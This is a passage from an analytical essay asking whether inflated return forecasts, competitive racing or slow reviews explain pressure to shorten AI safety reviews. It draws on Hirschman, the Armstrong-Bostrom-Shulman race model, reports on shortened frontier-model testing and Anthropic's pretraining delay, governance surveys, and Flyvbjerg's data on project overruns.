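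Hirschman drew a general principle from such cases. People underestimate their own ingenuity, so they would refuse many worthwhile projects if they saw the difficulties beforehand. If they underestimate the difficulties as well, the two errors cancel out, and they find the ingenuity once they have no choice. He added that exaggerating the benefits can have the same effect where the difficulties are too obvious to hide, which is a direct defence of inflated return forecasts.

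He observed that promoters had long known the trick. After the Second World War they presented many river schemes as copies of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American programme of dams, though river valleys differ greatly. Larkfield's product manager did something similar when she assumed the vendor's other client was typical.

Hirschman argues that difficulties should appear only after people have sunk enough money and prestige to be thoroughly "caught", because before that they will give up. A pre-launch review exists to bring difficulties out early, so on a literal reading his principle counts against it. But the mill's managers could not overlook dead bamboo, and the mill bore the cost. If Pellworth's system underpaid some claimants, the claimants would bear the cost, and the company might not notice the fault for years. Ingenuity can't help until someone does.

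Hirschman thought hidden difficulties were useful mainly for timid planners with little experience, and he hoped these planners would soon learn to do without them. Companies already hurrying to buy AI hardly need such encouragement. He also warned that combining exaggerated benefits with underestimated costs had often led to disaster. For projects whose troubles show early, he recommended starting with something like a pilot, run by an agency that would stay with the project. His examples are mostly projects that survived, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016) later tested whether his principle holds more widely.

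### Capability forecasts and return forecasts

A more specific reason to be patient with AI forecasts is that people have often underestimated the technology. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) surveyed 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics of which only one had been answered at the time. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. In 2026 AI resolved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

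One early success doesn't prove that 60% was too low, but it fits a pattern of low forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts, and forecasters with excellent records, underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests. But in a survey of predictions for 2025, described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on test scores, though too low on AI companies' revenue. Higher revenue for those companies benefits people who sell AI but means a larger bill for Larkfield.

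A forecast of what AI can do therefore differs from a forecast of what one company will get from it, and one can be too low while the other is too high. Larkfield's product manager might have reached her 40% by assuming that half of customers would try the assistant and that it would resolve 80% of their questions. If the model instead resolved 90% of the questions it got, but only 28% of customers tried it, it would resolve 25% of all contacts. She would have overestimated the return even though she underestimated the AI. Even a perfect model would resolve only 28% until more customers were willing to use it.

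The department must also turn the time saved into lower spending before the gain appears in its accounts, and rivals that buy the same assistant may cut their prices until customers have most of the gain. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US executives in which measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived, though the executives expected more later. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and extra demand, and less from cutting costs. A business case like Larkfield's, which rests entirely on cutting costs, may forecast the wrong kind of benefit.

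Better models could still make a disappointing project succeed, and a company that cancels too soon will lose that chance. But a product manager can't defend her forecast of returns by pointing out that past forecasts underestimated AI capability, because capability and returns are different and she had a reason to aim high.

### What late gains would mean for review

Suppose the economists who expect delayed returns are right about Larkfield. The assistant saves nothing in its first year, $2.4 million in its second and $4.8 million a year from the third to the tenth. Finance has already taken $4.8 million out of the first year's budget, so the department is short by the full amount. That shortfall is larger than the $1.8 million left by the assistant that resolved 25% of contacts. Anyone who believes in the J-curve should object to the September launch target at least as strongly as someone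 who thinks the forecast was too high.

They should also be relaxed about a delay. At 10% interest, the stream of savings is worth about $23 million today, and moving it back by three months costs roughly $0.5 million. A manager who expects full savings from the first day and counts postponed savings as lost, as Pellworth's did, would put the cost at $1.2 million. The cost could even be below $0.5 million, since staff can rewrite help pages and attend training while the reviewers work. But some learning needs real customers, which is a reason to run the pilot early. It also matters less that AI models soon go out of date, because the reorganised department outlasts them. Each new model still needs its own checks.

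The argument for patience supports safety review if managers apply it consistently. A manager can't easily argue that the savings need three years to arrive and also that the company can't spare three months for testing. She might reply that a rival who reorganises first will keep its lead, but that is a separate argument about competition.

Real managers may be less consistent. During the dip they have costs but no savings to show, and they may cut safety checks to reach the rising part of the curve sooner. This is an inference from the shape of the curve. McElheran and colleagues measured lost management routines at older plants and did not ask about safety review.

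### Telling a delay from a shortfall

The claim that forecasts are early rather than wrong is hard to refute. Syverson writes that productivity growth can be understated for well over a decade, and that slow growth despite wide use of AI would not show that AI was having no effect. This is reasonable for a national economy, but a company can't base its budget on a claim that ten years of poor results wouldn't disprove. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) gives a more definite schedule. Its method for scoring companies puts the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and has the value build up over 24 to 42 months. This schedule assumes that returns are delayed, so a forecast built on it can't be evidence that they are.

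The best evidence would come from following the same companies for years, including those that gave up on AI. If gains are only late, companies that started using AI in 2023 should do better in their third year than in their first, and the average should rise even with the failures included. Electronic health records are now old enough for researchers to ask whether their savings arrived late. For the economy as a whole, Luck's comparison with the 1990s suggests looking for faster growth in output as well as slower growth in hours.

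A company can also check whether it has invested in retraining and redesign. The J-curve predicts late gains from that investment, so it gives no reason to expect them at a company that bought licences and changed nothing else. If Larkfield never rewrote its help pages, it has not built the hidden asset that would produce later gains.

The assistant's record would give an earlier signal. If the share of contacts it resolves rises from 25% after one year to 31% after 18 months and 36% after two years, that looks like a delay. If the share stays at 25% after Larkfield has rewritten the pages and trained the staff, that looks like a shortfall. Before launch, the company would have to write down the figures it expects, because afterwards the product manager can always ask for another year.

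## The case that competition and slow reviews explain the pressure better

Suppose Larkfield's product manager had correctly forecast that the assistant would resolve 25% of contacts. Suppose also that a rival broadband company launched its own assistant in July, when Larkfield's privacy officer had not yet opened the file because eleven other projects were ahead of it in the queue. The chief operating officer would feel pressed to launch even though nobody had inflated a forecast. Some people think the pressure usually arises this way, because rivals make delay expensive and badly run reviews make it longer than it needs to be.

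### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how competition erodes safety. It describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses its level of precaution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

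Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all have settled on the same s. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains x × s × e/µ. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, it is now more likely by x to cause a disaster, so it loses x/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

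s = µ / (e × n)

or at full precautions if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both take full precautions and the danger disappears. It also disappears if µ rises to 2, because capability then counts for so much that cutting corners gains a team little.

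If the two teams at e = 1 and µ = 1 learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team always wins in this version, and its level of precaution equals its lead divided by e, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. Developers publish test scores for almost every new model, so their situation is closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows any team's capabilities.

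In the two-team example with no information, racing gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that a firm that cuts safety to get ahead encourages its competitors to do the same.

Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop competitors from developing unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each choose safe or unsafe development. If both are safe, each can expect a payoff of 59. A player who switches to unsafe development against a safe rival gets 121.6, unless a disaster wipes it out. Switching therefore has the higher expected payoff until the chance of disaster reaches about 52%. Once both players are unsafe, neither gains by becoming safe alone until the chance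 reaches about 92%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is slightly more hopeful. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a pause to an all-out race. At intermediate levels of danger, either joint racing or joint restraint can last. Restraint is more likely when firms are patient and safety work progresses faster, but racing remains possible even when safety work almost keeps pace with the fastest development.

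### Tests shortened before a launch

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet the May launch date its leaders had set. Members of the safety team told the newspaper that they had felt pressed to hurry, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. The tests did take place, so the account describes a shortened review, not a skipped one. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but does not prove, that competition influenced the schedule.

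In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week for its o3 model, whereas testing of GPT-4 had lasted six months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well explain part of the difference. But a person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and testers with only a few days would have to find such abilities much faster.

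That same month OpenAI revised its rules on dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed it to adjust its requirements, which could mean lowering them, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing.

Neither newspaper's account mentions a return forecast. This is only modest evidence for competition as the explanation, since the testers who spoke to reporters may not have known why the leaders chose the date.

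People inside these companies now describe the pressure openly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Employees and executives are well placed to observe this pressure, though it is also convenient for a company to believe that its rivals leave it no choice.

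Developers do sometimes pause training. OpenAI did so for two weeks in 2026 after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026).

### Whether forecasts set the size of the prize

A return forecast might still drive the race by making victory look more valuable. The model of Armstrong and colleagues hides this possibility because it fixes the value of winning at 1. But their e can be worked out from sums of money. If W is what a team expects from winning, R is what it expects if a rival wins, and D is what it expects after a disaster, then

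e = (W − R) / (W − D)

Suppose two laboratories expect $100 billion from winning, $50 billion from coming second and nothing after a disaster. Then e is 0.5 and, at µ = 1, both take full precautions. If an inflated forecast convinces both that winning will bring $200 billion, while second place still brings $50 billion, e rises to 0.75. Each then takes two-thirds of the possible precautions, and the forecast alone has raised the chance of disaster to 33%.

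If the laboratories also double their estimate of what second place is worth, e stays at 0.5 and they remain careful. If they think the loser gets nothing, e is 1 whether the winner gets $100 billion or $200 billion, so inflating the prize makes no difference. In this model, a developer's beliefs about how the returns will be shared matter more than its forecast of the total.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", the revenue available if it could sell to every possible customer, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf describes the industry as in an "outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Investors provide that cash because of forecasts, so among developers forecasts and competition are hard to separate. The developers' forecasts also depend on forecasts like Larkfield's,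 because customers will keep paying only if they expect savings.

Companies that buy AI are probably in a much weaker race. If its rival launches first, Larkfield may lose some customers, but it will still have a broadband business and, three months later, an assistant. Its e might be 0.2. At µ = 1, the model then predicts that even five competing companies would take full precautions. So if buyers of AI are cutting their reviews, the race model doesn't easily explain why.

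### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. It had listed its shares on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

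Amodei said Anthropic wanted the delay so it could improve the security guarding the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. No incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

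*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which had delayed some launches. The company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. An earlier article, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos for four months.

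Anthropic had rivals close behind and a forecast of an enormous market, and it still chose to wait. The race model allows for this, because a team that is ahead can use its lead to take precautions, and Karpf had written in September that Anthropic was winning. The decision is harder to reconcile with the idea that a large forecast leaves managers no room for safety. However, the forecast was for a market, not this AI model, and the model had no public launch date to miss.

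The delay may also have slowed progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small partly because research continues while the big training run waits. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale work will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

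Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI. Using its model, the group estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. Nobody outside the company can settle this yet. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, so investors showed no obvious disapproval, though one day's price can move for many reasons.

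Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies take more interest in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and considers its safety standards woefully inadequate. If Amodei is right, more competition does not have to reduce review. The effect depends on whether customers and recruits can see the review and care about it.

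### When the review is the problem

The other half of the argument is that the reviews themselves create pressure to skip them. At Larkfield, the privacy officer and the lawyers both send the vendor long questionnaires about customer data. Suppose each review catches 60% of serious faults. If they catch faults independently, the second finds 60% of the 40% that the first missed, or another 24% of the total. If they ask the same questions, the second finds almost nothing new and takes just as long. A company also wastes its reviewers' time if it puts a tool for summarising meetings through the same four checks as an assistant with access to billing records, and this lengthens the queue for the assistant.

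Delaying a launch can harm people as well as budgets. For example, a hospital tool might prevent two serious injuries a month by warning doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. A three-month review would then allow six injuries that the tool would have prevented, and these can't be made up later as Pellworth's postponed savings can. If there is a 5% chance that the tool has a fault that would injure 200 patients, and the review has a 60% chance of catching it, the review prevents six injuries on average, the same number that the delay allows. If the fault would injure fewer patients, or the review took four months, the hospital would do better to launch without the review.

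This calculation also depends on a forecast. If the tool's designers were too optimistic and it prevents only one injury a month, the review prevents six injuries, while the delay it causes allows three. Anyone who argues that a review is harmful because it delays a useful system therefore has to show that the system is as useful as its promoters expect.

The main evidence that reviews slow companies down comes from surveys. In June and July 2026, OneTrust and the research firm Sapio questioned 1,200 senior decision-makers in eight markets, at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. According to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the past year, and 33% had seen staff use unapproved AI because the official route took too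 long.

The 96% figure is consistent with reviews that slow only one project in ten. If a company runs 30 AI projects and each has an independent 10% chance of a slowdown, the chance that at least one slows down is 96%. The figure also doesn't distinguish delays in which reviewers found a fault from delays in which a form was waiting to be read.

The 33% figure is stronger evidence, because it describes reviews that fail by their own standards. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into an unapproved chatbot has bypassed every check, and the company may never find out. She probably has no savings target to meet, so an inflated forecast is unlikely to be her motive. But the figure is the share of decision-makers who had seen this happen, and a decision-maker could answer yes after seeing one careless colleague do it.

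Other answers suggest why reviews are slow. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only 17% of OneTrust's respondents put their organisations at the highest level of maturity, with governance built in by design. Some described their governance as "defined but slow and manual". Review most often slowed or complicated projects involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This may be appropriate, since an agent can do more damage than a tool that only drafts text.

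OneTrust sells software for managing such reviews, so it gains if executives believe that review is both necessary and too slow. In a June 2026 product presentation (OneTrust), the company warns that governance programmes that do not scale "become bottlenecks", and offers a catalogue of uses that staff can adopt without a new review. Channel Insider's *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance* reports that it also launched products alongside its 2025 survey, in which 44% of respondents complained of reviews that came late in development and 37% of manual reviews. The company's interest may have influenced which questions it asked, though that doesn't make the answers false.

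Similar surveys come from firms with similar interests. Protegrity, which sells data security, found in its survey that 82.9% of organisations had seen security or compliance reviews delay AI projects before launch, according to *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026). The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 46% of respondents named governance or compliance barriers as the top reason for AI projects underperforming. Yet Grant Thornton, in the report quoted by Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*, blames companies for deploying AI without building the means to show that it works safely, so a "governance barrier" can evidently mean too little governance as well as too much.

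### Telling the explanations apart

Shortening the queue would relieve the pressure whichever explanation is right, because a shorter delay means a smaller loss, whether that loss comes from inflated savings or a rival's head start. So a company that speeds up its reviews and then sees fewer bypasses learns little about the cause. It would learn more from the observations in the table.

| Observation | If inflated forecasts are to blame | If competition is to blame | If slow reviews are to blame |
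|---|---|---|---|
| The company corrects an inflated forecast | Reviews get longer | Little change | Little change |
| A rival launches early | Little change | Reviews get shorter | Little change |
| A project has no business case | Full review | Short review if rivals are close | Staff avoid review if the queue is long |
| The organisation has no rivals | Short review if it has promised savings | Full review | Staff avoid review if the queue is long |

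The first row could mislead. If managers have grown used to short reviews, as NASA engineers grew used to damaged seals, they may keep them short even after correcting the forecast, which would make competition look like the cause. A rival's launch may also lead managers to raise their own forecasts, so the order of events matters.

The cleanest test would compare projects within one company, because they face the same rivals and wait in the same review queue. If competition and slow reviews explain the pressure, the projects with the most inflated forecasts should get reviews about as long as those of other projects with similar risk. If their reviews are consistently shorter, the forecasts are probably adding to the pressure.

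## Do large projects return what was forecast?

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) is the biggest comparison of forecasts with results. It covers 2,062 public investments of eight types, including roads, dams and railways, in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. It tests whether return forecasts are generally too high by measuring how accurate the estimates were when officials approved each project.

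For each project, the researchers divided the actual cost by the cost in the final business case, after adjusting for inflation, and did the same with benefits. A cost figure of 1.40 means a 40% overrun, and a benefit figure of 0.66 means a 34% shortfall. The costs are for construction, and the benefits are for the first year, measured in whatever unit the planners chose, such as passengers, vehicles or electricity.

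No agency collects such figures, so Flyvbjerg and his associates spent more than 20 years gathering them from accounts, auditors' records and earlier studies. They discarded about a quarter of the cost data and half of the benefit data, often because they could not tell which year's prices an estimate used. This left 1,603 projects with cost figures and 786 with benefit figures, but only 327 with both. Tests on the whole collection and on the 327 alone gave similar results.

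The table gives the average for each type, with the number of projects in brackets. The last column divides the cost figure by the benefit figure to show roughly how much the forecasts overstated the benefit-cost ratio.

| Type | Cost overrun | Benefit shortfall | Benefit-cost ratio too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 96% (243) | 11% (84) | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 41% (6) | 58% (4) | 236% |
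| Rail | 40% (264) | 34% (74) | 112% |
| Tunnels | 36% (48) | 19% (23) | 68% |
| Power plants | 36% (100) | 6% (23) | 45% |
| Buildings | 36% (24) | 1% (20) | 37% |
| Bridges | 32% (49) | 4% (26) | 38% |
| Roads | 24% (869) | 4% (532) | 29% |
| All, weighted by number | 39% (1,603) | 6% (786) | 48% |

On average, no type of project cost less or delivered more than forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasts overstate benefit-cost ratios by about 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. That range fits railways and dams better than roads, which supply more than half of the cost data and whose ratios were overstated by about 29%. They also give the cost overrun for dams as 85% in their text and 96% in their table, and only the higher figure fits their overall average.

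Most of the bias is in the cost forecasts. Projects delivered 94% of their forecast benefits on average, which Flyvbjerg and Bester grant could be called surprisingly good for an economic prediction. (The rows of their table give a figure closer to 92%.) Errors in the benefit forecasts alone would have made the average forecast benefit-cost ratio about 6% too high, compared with 39% for errors in the cost forecasts alone.

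Roads raise the average benefit figure because they make up 532 of the 786 projects behind it. The other 254 projects delivered about 83% of the benefits their planners forecast. Individual projects also vary widely around these averages. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports on an earlier set of 208 transport projects in which half of the road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, with about as many too low as too high.

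Overestimating benefits by 6% would hardly affect safety review. Pellworth, the insurer, cancelled its review only because its forecast was more than 2.4 times the true benefit. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, the average forecast was 1.06 times the true benefit, and the average rail forecast was 1.5 times. The figure for bus rapid transit is close to Pellworth's threshold, but it is based on only four projects. Construction overruns don't affect Pellworth's calculation, because the company has spent that money whether or not it delays the launch. Overruns could still do harm if a project reached its reviewers late and short of cash, but Flyvbjerg and Bester collected no data on reviews.

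An inflated forecast did not necessarily mean a bad project either. Larkfield's business case had a benefit-cost ratio of 4. With the average errors in the table, the true ratio would be 2.7, and with the errors of a typical railway it would be 1.9. The projects most at risk are those that only just won approval. With average errors, a project approved on a ratio of 1.4 would lose money.

### First-year benefits and missing projects

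Counting only the first year may understate the benefits of projects that take time to attract users, and would miss the late gains that the productivity J-curve predicts. Flyvbjerg and Bester would have preferred to measure benefits over each project's whole life, but those figures rarely exist. They defend the first year as a proxy because, where later figures do exist, projects that start below forecast tend to stay below it. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its opening year, and numbers had still not caught up with the forecast after 20 years.

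That defence is reasonable for trains, though those who make it don't say how often a project that starts slowly catches up. It is weaker for software, because passengers can use a new railway at once, while a company may have to reorganise before it can use new software. Usage also differs from financial return. A road can carry as many vehicles as planners expected and still save drivers less time than promised.

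The collection leaves out many projects. Managers who keep good records probably run their projects well, and managers with embarrassing results have reason to withhold them. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore think that true overruns and shortfalls are larger than the table suggests. They also admit that governments build mainly the projects that look best on paper, so the optimizer's curse may explain part of the error. Since the data contain no rejected projects, they can't show how much of the error comes from project selection and how much from the forecasters. The source of the error makes no difference to a finance department, which puts the winning forecast in its budget.

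Forecasts have not clearly improved with experience. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), Flyvbjerg found no trend in cost overruns across 1,271 projects, but across 625 projects benefits fell further short of forecast by about 0.5% a year. In the 327 projects with both figures, cost overruns shrank slightly and benefits stayed level relative to forecast. In ENR's *Study*, a trade-press report, he attributes the lack of progress to people having "the same brains in 1927 as in 1960 and 2013". That can't be the whole explanation, because people forecast road traffic far better than rail traffic.

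### Do benefits make up for cost overruns?

Hirschman argued that ingenuity typically rescues troubled projects. If he were right, benefits would usually exceed their forecast by more than costs exceeded theirs. Flyvbjerg tested this and found that in 80% of projects they did not. The comparison must rest on the 327 projects with both cost and benefit figures, so benefits failed this test in roughly 260 projects and passed it in 65.

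A few projects bring far more benefit than forecast. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45% more than forecast and brought 90% more benefit. A light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78% more and brought 158% more benefit. Flyvbjerg checked whether a few such successes outweighed the many disappointments, as they might for an investor in start-ups, and found that the disappointments outweighed the successes.

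Hirschman studied only 11 projects. According to his biographer, many of the managers he interviewed told him that their projects had failed, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. The paper mill he had presented as a success later failed too.

Of the three critics who answered Flyvbjerg in 2018, Lepenies objected to judging qualitative work by a large statistical sample, and Graham Room, in *The Hiding Hand*, wanted to count wider effects on development as well as direct benefits. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, replied with a survey of transport research in which wider effects, where they existed, typically added 10% to 20% to the benefits. Adding 20% would raise the average benefit figure from 0.94 to about 1.13, still well below the cost figure of 1.39.

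For *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018), Ika asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory on a seven-point scale. He found Hirschman's pattern about four times as common as its opposite. Flyvbjerg pointed out that people tend to remember their own projects favourably. He also noted that Ika had counted ratings of 4 to 7 as success and 1 to 3 as failure, so random answers would have counted as success 57% of the time.

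*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), a later study, is harder to dismiss because it measures benefits in money over 40 years. It values the electricity from 43 dams at the cost of generating the same amount from fossil fuels, and finds that 32 of them were worth more than they cost. Fourteen of these ran more than 10% over budget but still gained a total of $11.3 billion, which the study credits to Hirschman's principle. Another nine dams ran over budget and lost a total of $2.3 billion.

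Their test is easier to pass than Flyvbjerg's, which asks whether benefits beat the forecast by more than costs did. Only seven of the fourteen dams meet his standard. The other seven came out ahead because their planned benefits exceeded their planned costs by a wide enough margin. Even so, 19 of the 43 dams delivered over 10% more benefit than forecast, whereas the dams in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data fell 11% short on average. The samples differ, but part of the gap may come from counting decades of electricity instead of one year's, which supports advising companies to be patient.

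### The dispute over error and deception

The most heated argument is about why costs overrun. In 2018 Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the findings of an earlier study as "myths" and "fake news". That study covered 258 transport projects and later grew into the larger collection. This report takes the two critics' objections from quotations in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), a paper by their opponents.

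Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected to measuring cost overruns from the decision to build, and preferred to measure them from the contract. Suppose a government approves a railway at $100 million, designers add two stations, the contractor signs for $130 million and the final bill is $140 million. The overrun is 40% from the decision to build but only 8% from the contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that the contract is the right baseline for judging a builder, but argued that the decision to build is right for judging what the decision-makers knew. Return forecasts are part of what decision-makers rely on, so the decision to build is a sound baseline here.

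Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also said that the sample was unrepresentative and should have contained 383 projects. The reply was that the original study had already described its sample as unrepresentative, and that a sample is large enough if its result is statistically significant. Only the first point addresses representativeness. Statistical significance means that chance is unlikely to explain the overruns in the 258 projects studied, but it can't show that projects without records also overran. That claim rests on the argument that badly run projects hide their figures.

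The critics had a weaker case on how common overruns are. The original study found overruns in 86% of projects, and an earlier study by Love, one of the critics, had found them in 95%.

Researchers disagree about what causes overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blamed errors that arise when a project changes in scope or proves more complex than expected. Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed optimism and deliberate underestimation. Flyvbjerg and Bester illustrate the difference with the head of a large infrastructure company, who attributed a high-speed railway's overrun to slow construction, difficult ground and rising prices. They agreed that all three had happened, but told him that railways often meet such trouble and that he had assumed without good reason that his would not.

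Both accounts of that railway can be true, since one describes what went wrong and the other explains why nobody had allowed for it. The optimism account explains more, because most of the forecasts in Flyvbjerg's earlier transport data, apart from those for road traffic, are wrong in the same direction. Accidents alone would not produce that pattern, and these forecasts did not become more accurate as methods improved.

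Deception is harder to establish. A one-sided pattern of errors could come from honest optimism, from lies or from the way governments choose projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that some planners have admitted on the record to underestimating costs so that their projects would win approval. These admissions show that deception happens, but not how often. Forecasters asked to explain their errors did not name optimism as a main cause, though people may not notice their own optimism.

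Whether a product manager believes an inflated forecast or invented it could matter for safety review. A manager who believes it will think that each month of testing loses a large sum. One who invented it knows that the delay costs less than her business case implies, but she may still rush the reviewers to avoid awkward questions about the figure. This is an inference, as none of these studies followed a project as far as its safety checks.

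### What happened to IT projects

The evidence closest to AI is in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022). Its dataset covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from private sources, and includes both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. On average the projects cost 1.8 times the estimate, but the median project came in on budget, and overruns were about as common as underruns.

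A minority of disasters explains the difference. In 495 projects, about 11% of those with cost data, the bill was more than double the estimate. (The paper also gives this share as 26.5%, apparently of a smaller group.) Costs in this group follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme results are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. The share of the group that costs more than x times its estimate is

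(2 / x)^1.3

By this formula, of the projects that more than doubled in cost, about 41% more than quadrupled and 12% cost over ten times the estimate. The group's average cost is about 8.7 times the estimate, which is enough to produce the overall figure of 1.8 with the other 89% of projects coming in roughly on budget. The worst case was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

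An average is therefore a poor guide to a single IT project, and even the average is unstable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that part of the extreme tail falls off so slowly that the average never settles, however many projects are added.

They suggest that the disasters happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. They simulated 5,000 systems of 300 components each, linked a few components to many others, and let one component go over budget and pass its overrun along the links. The totals also followed a power law, so linked components can produce such a pattern. But the simulation started from two heavily connected components and overruns of up to 280 times, so extreme results were likely from the outset. The idea is still plausible for an assistant like Larkfield's, which has to work with billing records, help pages and the phone system.

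The private projects cost 1.4 times the estimate on average, compared with 2.1 times for the public ones. But the private firms may not be typical. Only 29 of the 367 that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms that track their results carefully probably manage projects better than most. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects.

Later figures are sparse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense report for fiscal year 2020 in which only 35% of IT projects were within budget. That is much worse than their own median suggests, but the figures cover one department with unusually complicated needs.

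The main gap in the evidence on return forecasts is data on benefits. The researchers tried to collect forecast and actual benefits for the IT projects, but their analysis covers costs, working time and schedules, so it doesn't show whether the systems saved what their business cases promised. They do mention research suggesting that managers who ignore rare, extreme outcomes may neglect testing and quality assurance. This is close to the claimed link between forecasts and review, but they mention it only in passing and didn't measure testing themselves.

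### How far roads can stand in for software

Software projects share the conditions that seem to make infrastructure forecasts too optimistic. Someone who wants the project writes the estimate, several proposals compete for the same money, and the results arrive after the approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester found few differences between countries or periods, and Flyvbjerg has written that the same problems affect IT systems. AI projects probably have at least some of them too.

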